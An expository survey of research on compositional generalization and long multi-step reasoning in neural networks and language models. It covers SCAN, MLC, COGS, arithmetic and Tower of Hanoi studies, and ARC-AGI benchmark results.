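Lake and Baroni conceded that the new-verb test might give a network too little evidence that "jump" works like "walk", so they added a few combinations with "jump" to the training set. Adding eight brought accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 brought it to 88.4%. The network could learn how "jump" combines with other words, but only gradually and from many examples, whereas a person can use a new verb with "twice" as soon as they learn it. A network trained to translate English into French showed the same weakness. After a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" with an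 invented French equivalent, it correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy".

There were two reasons for caution about SCAN itself. First, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that it did not always measure the generalization it was meant to. Some networks that did well on SCAN did badly when the task was reversed and they had to work out the command from the actions. Second, in 2017 nobody had checked how well people do on such a test. Lake and Baroni only suspected that people would find it easy.

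Newer network designs alone did not solve the problem. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that later recurrent networks scored 12.5% on the new-verb test. An ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models, got more than 99% of the new-verb commands wrong after training on SCAN, even though it can relate any word of its input directly to any other.

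### Practice at learning new words

That transformer result comes from Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, where it serves as the baseline for a different way of training the same kind of network. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and in MLC the network practises on a long stream of tiny invented languages:

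1. A program makes up a language at random. Four of its words stand for one symbol each, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the symbols of the words around them.
2. The program writes up to 14 study examples in this language, with their translations, and up to 10 new instructions.
3. The network receives the study examples and one of the new instructions together in its context window, and produces a translation.
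4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights.
5. The program moves on to another language. There are 100,000 of them, and the network goes through the whole set 50 times.

A word that stands for a symbol in one language may be a function in the next, so storing word meanings in its weights doesn't help the network. The network reduces its loss across languages by learning a general procedure for working out the meanings from the study examples and combining them. After training the network, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and gave it a language it had never seen, so it could learn the new words only in context.

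They gave 25 people the same task, with nonsense words as the instructions and rows of coloured circles as the answers. "Dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeated the preceding word's circle three times, and "kiki" swapped the order of what came before and after it. So "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red, and "dax fep kiki lug" would mean blue, red, red, red. The 14 study examples stayed on the screen while the participants answered.

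People got 80.7% of the new instructions exactly right. When the answer had to be longer than any in the study examples, they got 72.5% right. Recurrent networks had failed this kind of test on SCAN. People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave each word one circle, as though "fep" were a colour too. In others, they kept the circles in the order of the words, answering red, blue to an instruction like "dax kiki lug".

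The best of ten trained networks got 82.4% right overall and 77.8% on the longer answers when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. The sampled answers included the two kinds of error people made, but in different proportions. Of the network's errors, 56.3% gave each word its own circle, compared with 24.4% of people's. Lake and Baroni had replaced some of the correct answers in training with errors of these kinds, at about the human rate, which makes the resemblance less impressive. The network did learn for itself to combine the words of a new language correctly after seeing only a few examples.

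For SCAN they used a simpler version of the method, which keeps the benchmark's vocabulary but shuffles the meanings of its words from one episode to the next. Errors on the new-verb test fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. In another benchmark, COGS, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. In one part, "hedgehog" appears in training only as the subject of a sentence, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". This part is close to Hadley's harder test. On the 18 COGS tasks that involve new uses of words, MLC cut errors from 6.08% to 0.87%.

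But MLC got every answer wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three parts of COGS that involve new sentence structures. In one of these, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and the network then has to interpret sentences where such a phrase is the subject, like "The pizza in the oven burned". Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the ones practised, but does not automatically extend to other kinds of generalization. Its success with longer answers in the invented languages suggests that the right practice might fix the length problem, but they left this to future work. They also noted that nobody had tried MLC on the full complexity of natural language.

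### Giving a language model the commands in pieces

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave the length test to code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, without training it further. Each prompt contained 14 translated commands as examples and a long command to translate. The model got 16.7% right. When the examples also spelled out the reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, it got 16.2% right.

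Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. They first showed the model eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) breaks "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model then translated the pieces in order, with each answer added to the context window to help with the next. Accuracy rose to 99.7%, or 13 errors in the whole test. In one error, the model correctly translated a phrase with "around" as four repetitions, but then translated the same phrase with "thrice" as nine repetitions instead of twelve.

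This success has to be judged against the help the prompt gave. The 14 translations were meant to cover the meaning of every SCAN word, the eight breakdowns taught the strategy, and the whole language has only about 20 grammar rules. The networks of 2017 had to work out the rules from thousands of examples. However, people also learned their invented language from 14 examples, in stages. The model's low scores without the breakdown show that it could understand every part of a command and still fail to put a long one together in one go. Two weaker models also gained from the method, but less, reaching 76.0% and 60.7%.

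In 2023, Lake and Baroni still considered systematicity an open question for large models, based on preliminary experiments with GPT-4. Since then, models trained on large amounts of ordinary text have stopped struggling with COGS. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) report earlier work in which such models had no trouble with phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects, unsurprisingly, since they had seen the structure many times. Tests like COGS are now informative mainly about small networks trained from scratch, where researchers can control exactly what the network has seen.

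### More data or more varied data

An early test of whether more training data would be enough to solve this problem had mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged a benchmark in which a network must translate questions into a formal language. It found that more data kept helping, but new combinations remained difficult at every training set size.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got a clearer result from artificial tasks that combine modules instead of words. Each module is a set of weights for a small network. A task blends a few modules, and a second network, given the identities of those modules, has to reproduce the blend's output for any input. Choosing 3 modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, even before varying the strength of each module in the blend, and the number grows steeply as tasks use more modules. Redhardt and colleagues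 trained plain networks, with no special mechanism for combining things, on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

The networks learned to handle combinations that were not in their training data. With 16 modules, three used in each task, they accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the task description was a list of numbers, an English instruction or a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Bigger networks did better given enough data, though they also have more capacity to memorise.

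Redhardt and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They proved that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising the tasks one by one takes a number of units that grows exponentially. The general solution therefore becomes simpler relative to memorisation as the family grows, and earlier work indicates that gradient descent often favours simple solutions. However, the theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists. They have not proved that training will find it, and they do not know what a suitable training set for real-world data would look like.

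Scale helped only when the training tasks included every module and no group of modules appeared only in isolation from the others. If a group did, different rules could produce the same training examples, and the training data would not determine which was right. SCAN's new-verb test breaks the equivalent condition. "Jump" never occurs with "twice" or "around" in training, so the examples leave the meaning of "jump twice" open. People answer correctly because they expect a new verb to behave like other verbs, and MLC works by giving a network practice that instils this expectation. The 2017 failure therefore reflects the assumptions networks make about new words more than their ability to combine familiar ones.

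Experiments that test the variety and amount of training data separately mostly support this reading. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that vision models learned to recognise new combinations of features when their training data were diverse, but that more data alone was not enough. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used SCAN and varied only the number of distinct commands in a training set of 100,000 examples. Networks trained on fewer distinct commands did worse on new ones. In *COGITAO* (2025), networks with 25 million weights were no better than those with 1 million at combining visual rules.

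Moisio and colleagues apply the idea to the sentence structures that had defeated MLC. Researchers had often concluded that transformers handle new words well and new structures poorly. Moisio and colleagues noticed that the benchmarks contain many different words but very few kinds of structure. They count "a cat" and "the mice" as one kind of noun phrase because the same grammatical rule builds both, while "a cat on a mat" needs another rule. When they added more kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training data, using plurals, adjectives and so on, transformers did better on "the pizza in the oven". Across more than a hundred variants of SCAN, success correlated as strongly with the variety of structures as with the variety of words.

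These networks are small and the languages artificial, so the result does not show that variety explains every failure of a large model. It does remove one reason to think that transformers have a special weakness with structure. Some researchers object that the structural tests are unfair because the training data contains no evidence that a subject may take the same form as an object. Moisio and colleagues think the tests are reasonable because a learner that has seen enough other structures can infer this.

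### Papers that blame the architecture

Two papers from 2026 argue that better data will not solve the problem. Eponon and colleagues blame the architecture, which they say permits systematic behaviour but does not require it. They compare techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and meta-learning to a patch in Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy had to add a special assumption about the motion of Mercury and Venus to explain why they never appear opposite the Sun, whereas in Copernicus's system this follows from the layout of the orbits. Eponon and colleagues propose an architecture that separates reasoning, purpose and memory, and they expect systematic behaviour to follow from it, but so far it is only a conceptual framework.

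Their evidence is weaker than their logic. They cite SCAN and the ARC-AGI puzzles as showing that networks cannot recombine what they know, but changes in training or prompting have since overcome the SCAN failures, and GPT-6 Astra has done well on ARC-AGI-3. They also cite models that solve competition mathematics but stumble on two simple problems chained together, a failure that has as much to do with carrying out steps as with combining concepts. Their logical point, that an architecture that allows a network to be systematic can also allow it not to be, does not depend on these examples.

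Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already built rigorous abstractions, and that making models larger will not give them such abstractions in other fields. They propose writing the abstractions down first, as formal logic or networks of linked facts, then using them to generate training examples for many small specialist models.

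Belova and colleagues oppose scaling, but their proposal is not far from Redhardt's findings. They cite evidence that coverage and diversity can matter more than scale, and a generator that works from explicit rules is one way to get coverage. The disagreement is over whether a huge and varied body of text already provides enough coverage. Judging by the COGS results, it does for everyday English. Nobody can tell in advance whether it does for a specialised field with few texts, and Belova and colleagues have not yet shown that their specialist models would do better there than a large general model.

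### What is left of the 1988 argument

The MLC network, an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million weights and no added symbolic components, learned new words and combined them about as well as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is therefore wrong if it means that networks cannot behave systematically.

The claim that a systematic mind must represent the parts of its thoughts has held up better. When a network handled new combinations well, Redhardt and colleagues could use a simple formula to identify a task's modules from the network's internal activity. When it did not, the formula was much less reliable. Similarly, four image generators tended to succeed on prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt" when the parts were easy to identify from the generator's activity. This does not make the networks symbol systems. Chalmers had argued that a pattern spread over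 many units could represent the parts of a thought without being a string of symbols, which is a natural description of what Redhardt's networks learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the parts must be represented, but they underestimated what training could produce.

Fodor and McLaughlin's version of the argument, that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematicity, still holds. Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment practically demonstrates it, since the same transformer failed SCAN's new-verb test after ordinary training and passed it after MLC. The argument is now a much weaker objection to networks in particular, because Aizawa's machine shows that using symbols does not guarantee systematicity either. Even the human brain may not guarantee it. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine concepts, and adults in their experiment got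 nearly one instruction in five wrong.

Neural networks come with no guarantee that they will handle new combinations of known words correctly, which is a practical problem for anyone using them. A programmer who writes an explicit rule for "twice" can inspect it and know it will apply to any verb. A trained network may have learned the same rule, or something that agrees with it on every example so far, and the only way to find out is to test it on combinations outside its training.

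## Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi: carrying out many steps

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, you move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Each move is easy, but it is hard to apply a simple rule so many times without a mistake, which SCAN's length test had required on a smaller scale.

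If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, so a small difference in p matters much more on a long task than on a short one. A solver that gets 99% of moves right would finish three disks 93% of the time, but ten disks only about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99.9% per move it would finish ten disks 36% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90% of the time.

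The formula assumes that the solver never corrects a mistake. Suppose the solver with 99% accuracy checks every move, catches 99 of every 100 errors and retries those moves. About one move in 10,000 then goes wrong, and the solver's chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle rises from almost zero to about 90%.

### Long multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) tested how well language models chain simple steps together. The tasks included multiplying numbers of up to five digits and solving logic puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, and what they own, from clues such as "Arnold is in the third house." When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest multiplication problems to nearly zero on the largest, and fell in the same way on the logic puzzles as the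 researchers added houses and clues.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model was then almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the training examples had every step written out. Continuing to train long after the scores had levelled off cost $90,000 and did not improve results on larger problems. Covering every product up to five digits by five would have taken 9.1 billion examples, which they estimated would cost $12 million, or $700 million with the steps included.

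Their explanation was that the models match fragments of problems they have seen instead of applying a general procedure. In multiplication, matching fragments can produce some correct digits. In 347 × 628 = 217,916, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8, and the first digits of the two numbers give a good guess at the first digit of the answer. But the 9 in the hundreds place requires three products (3 × 8, 4 × 2 and 7 × 6) and a carry that depends on three more. The models often got the outer digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

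Dziri and colleagues also broke each problem into its intermediate calculations and found that those in correctly solved problems had appeared in the fine-tuning examples much more often than those in failed ones. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size the model had not trained on, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written working. This is good evidence that this fine-tuned GPT-3 was matching fragments it had seen, although the evidence is correlational and nobody could count the fragments in the web text GPT-3 first learned from.

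Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at each step and c the chance of getting back to a correct state after a mistake. As the number of steps grows, the probability of being right settles at no more than c/(c + ε). They took c to be tiny, because a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right answer by luck. The proof is sound, but it covers only solvers that do not check their work. If a solver that rereads its work has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step (ε) and, after a mistake, a 9% chance at each step of finding and repairing it (c), it could stay right 90% of the time however long the task.

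### The same sums in 2026

Later models learned to write out and correct long working before answering. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten of them on 31 October. Each model had to give exact answers to 220 problems and could write up to 32,768 tokens, the fragments of words or numbers that models read and write. The paper mentions no calculator. The table shows how many problems each of five models answered exactly right.

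| Model | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (of 120) | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 120 | 60 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 120 | 60 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 120 | 60 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 120 | 59 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The leading models can therefore now multiply numbers of the sizes GPT-4 failed at, as well as 20-digit numbers. They still make mistakes when the work is very long. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes about as many steps as solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 out of 20 of these additions right, which would mean roughly one error in 20,000 digits if its errors were independent, though 20 problems are too few for a firm estimate. Its wrong answers looked just like its right ones. Gemini and the open models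 mostly failed more visibly, by running out of tokens.

The improvement depends heavily on writing out the steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of products right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models can now do more than 90% of three-digit products with no written reasoning, but even the best cannot do five-digit products, which most people could not do in their heads either. One likely reason models fail is that each middle digit of the product depends on distant digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a network trained in the ordinary way failed to connect all of these digits, while a network trained by another method succeeded.

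### Four puzzles from Apple

In June 2025 a team at Apple argued that written reasoning had not solved the underlying problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used puzzles because they could make them longer without changing the rules, and because a simulator could check every move:

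- The Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping. With n of each colour it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models made 25 attempts at each size. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens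 left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve on either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since working out a solution should be harder than following one, and suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

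### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and was written largely with Claude Opus. Lawsen made three objections. First, long answers run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot list the moves for more than 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped early, remarking that the pattern continues. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for reliable statistics.

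The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzle sizes in question from a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Output limits do not explain the remaining failures, because the models went wrong long before they reached those limits. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Lawsen noted that the collapse comes well before the limit and attributed it to models cutting their answers short, which might explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move.

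Two reruns in 2025 support this division of the blame. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings. It reliably managed 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out output limits, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens per answer, found that no answer was cut off, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced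 Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sharp collapse in tests on nine puzzles.

### Why accuracy falls off a cliff

The measured accuracy does not decline smoothly like pⁿ, as it would if the models' errors were random and independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, though the rule is the same.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs which earlier tokens matter for the next one. To write the next move, a model should rely on the positions of a few disks and ignore hundreds of similar-looking moves. Raju and Netrapalli propose that attention is always slightly off target, that these small errors add up as the text grows, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses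 a threshold. In its simplest case, their formula for the accuracy on a task of length c is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent slips that also gave 63% at 100 steps would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accumulating noise therefore produces a flat stretch followed by a steep drop, which can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

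They repeated the Hanoi test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, numbering the disks at random to prevent memorised answers and giving the models the algorithm. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's test, and the formula fitted the curve, as it did on most of their eight tasks. This is better evidence for the shape of the decline than for its cause, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and a version with different assumptions about the noise fits about as well. The formula also failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro could add numbers by any method, and worked only when the prompt specified one.

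Raju and Netrapalli found some practical support for this idea by changing the prompt. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, so that digits were harder to confuse, and it then multiplied more accurately than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt.

On this account, supplying the algorithm did not help because the models' difficulty was keeping track of where they were in it. *LEAD* (2026) likewise cites recent work that traces such failures to execution more often than to planning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes experiments by Sinha and colleagues in which models looked up words in a dictionary and kept a running sum. Errors already in the text led to more errors, whatever the size of the model, but this effect disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

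### A million moves without a mistake

If a long and cluttered context is the problem, starting afresh at every step should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning. Each call included only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position.

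Several calls voted on each move, and the first answer to get three votes ahead won. If a single call is right with probability p, and wrong calls all agree on the same wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini made an error about once in 1,000 moves. With k = 3, the formula gives an error rate after voting of about one in a billion, or roughly a 0.1% chance of any mistake in a million moves. The formula assumes that calls fail independently, but some steps confused the model repeatedly. Meyerson and colleagues therefore threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the whole solution contained no errors.

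This result shows that the failure at eight disks was not a permanent barrier, but people had supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so it does not show that a small model can plan a million moves. The approach would be harder to use on a task that nobody knows how to divide into small steps, or on one where most calls get a step wrong, because voting then favours the wrong answer.

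Mohsenvand went further and obtained a guarantee. The *Sketchpad* system trains a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do arithmetic on a grid with only three cells visible at a time. Each column of an addition has two cells, each blank or one of ten digits, and either a carry or no carry, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible cases. Multiplication, division and the other operations bring the total to 2,446. Mohsenvand tested the model on every case and proved that a model that gets them all right will be right on numbers of any length, provided that the ordinary program that moves the view is correct. The trained system solved all 220 problems in the comparison above, while the original small model had solved 23.

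The proof requires that the model see only the current cells. Mohsenvand also proved that if a model can read its own earlier steps, as in ordinary written reasoning, passing any finite set of tests does not guarantee that it will be right on longer problems. So we can be certain that a network has learned a rule only if we limit what it sees so strictly that we can list every case.

### Code, proofs and paper

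Lawsen's models wrote a program that could list the 32,767 moves instead of listing them directly, as anyone would in practice. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that non-transformer networks trained to add five-digit numbers with a tool went on to add 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

Computer-checked proofs work in a similar way. Marcus thought OpenAI's October mathematics might owe its success to Lean, a proof checker that rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before. An agent can rewrite a rejected step until it passes, so a longer proof takes more time but is no less accurate. This helps explain how AI can produce long, correct proofs while the best models still make mistakes on a 1,000-digit sum. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. *Sketchpad* has the same weakness. It never makes an arithmetic error, but a version trained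 for conversation set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately barred tools. They compare the models to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software gives the answer at once, when the teacher wants to know whether the student understands. That is a fair reason for the rule, but a student in an exam also has paper, and someone playing the Tower of Hanoi can see where the disks are and easily spot an illegal move. The models had to keep track of every disk through a long list of their own moves. Their study gave no human scores for comparison, and many people would probably also lose their place in a written list of 255 moves.

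Written reasoning is a model's closest equivalent to working on paper, because the model still carries out each step itself, whereas a program carries out the steps for it. A model that relies on code may still have the general idea, because a correct program for any number of disks states the full rule, which a list of moves does not. But Hanoi programs are common on the web, so a model could have reproduced one from its training data, an objection that Shojaee and colleagues raise themselves. They accept that code would be better evidence on a puzzle with no published solution, where the model would have to work out the rule before writing the program.

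Some long tasks cannot be handed to a program. For example, a model that reads 300 contracts to find every clause that lets a supplier raise its prices has to judge each contract itself. Code can do little more than give the model one contract at a time and compare the results of repeated readings.

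## The ARC-AGI tests: learning a new rule from little evidence

In an ARC-AGI puzzle the solver has to work out the rule, usually from three or four examples, whereas a player of the Tower of Hanoi is told the rules at the start. Chollet published the first set of puzzles in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. AI systems did badly on the puzzles for five years, and critics often cited them as evidence that deep learning could not form abstractions. By November 2026 the best models scored 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on a harder set. They could also finish unfamiliar games, without instructions, in fewer moves than most people who finish them.

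### Chollet's formula

Chollet gave his definition as a formula:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value that whoever does the measuring places on reaching it.
- P, for priors, is the fraction of the solution that the system already had before it began practising.
- E, for experience, is the amount of new and relevant information the system received during practice, on the same scale as P.
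- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the fraction of the solution that the system still has to supply, given its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles every practice case.
- p is the probability that practice goes a particular way. The sum covers only the ways that end with the task solved, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets less credit.

The fractions come from the lengths of computer programs. Chollet measures the information in a solution by the length of the shortest program that would solve the task. If the system's starting knowledge halves the length needed to specify that program, P is 0.5.

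Suppose two systems always learn a certain game, with ω and θ equal to 1, generalisation difficulty (GD) equal to 0.4 and prior knowledge (P) equal to 0.1. One needs little practice, with E at 0.3, and scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs more, with E at 0.7, and scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A program that contains the complete solution before it starts scores zero, however well it plays, because it has nothing left to generalise, which makes GD 0.

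Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, where the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest solution to the practice cases can therefore fail on new ones, as it did for the network that identified cows by the grass around them.

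No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system. Chollet instead designed a test that controls the terms in the denominator. It limits experience by giving every solver the same few examples. It controls priors by using puzzles that rely only on knowledge some developmental psychologists believe people are born with: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be counted and compared, and shapes have positions, symmetries and insides. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things such as cats. Chollet added that researchers should not use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and every large language model has more.

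### One puzzle in words

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and its correct output. The solver then receives a new input and has to build the output, including choosing the size of the grid, with every cell correct. The grids have at most 30 cells on a side and ten colours. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and kept 200 of them private so that nobody could train on them.

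In one of his puzzles, a red object has to move toward a blue one until they touch. A simplified version might have these two examples:

- A row has a red cell in column 2 and a blue cell in column 7. In the output, the red cell is in column 6.
- A column has a red cell in row 1 and a blue cell in row 9. In the output, the red cell is in row 8.

The first example fits at least three rules: move the red cell four places right, put it in column 6, or move it until it touches the blue cell. Only the last rule also fits the second example. The test input might have a red L-shape to the right of a large blue block, and the answer would be to slide the L left until it touches the block. Neither example has an L-shape or a movement to the left. People still find the answer quickly because they see one object moving until it touches another.

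### Scores on the grid puzzles

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, even though models had grown enormously in between. ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes this to models answering without first reasoning, which it says limits them to retrieving and blending patterns from their training data. As of March 2026, even the newest models did poorly on the original puzzles when they answered without reasoning first.

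Scores rose once systems did more computation on each puzzle while solving it. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize and ran a contest in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. The leading entries briefly trained their networks on each puzzle's own examples, a technique called test-time training. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had reached 87.5%.

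That score cost o3 $4,500 per puzzle, according to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, while an average person solves one in about 30 seconds. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules involve more steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025) that plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored only in the single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. He said the puzzles expose gaps that scaling up models does not close by itself.

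The winning entry in that year's contest solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the organisers named the refinement loop as the main theme of the year. The system proposes a solution, often as a short program, checks it against the puzzle's examples, which any correct solution must reproduce, and revises it until it fits. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle.

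The table gives some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* for the second half of 2026. The last column is for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. If a model was tested with both ARC Prize's harness and one from its developer, the table gives the higher score, which came from the developer's harness.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
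| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Small systems have improved too. In the 2026 contest, where entries run on limited hardware without internet access, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards. In that entry, several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers.

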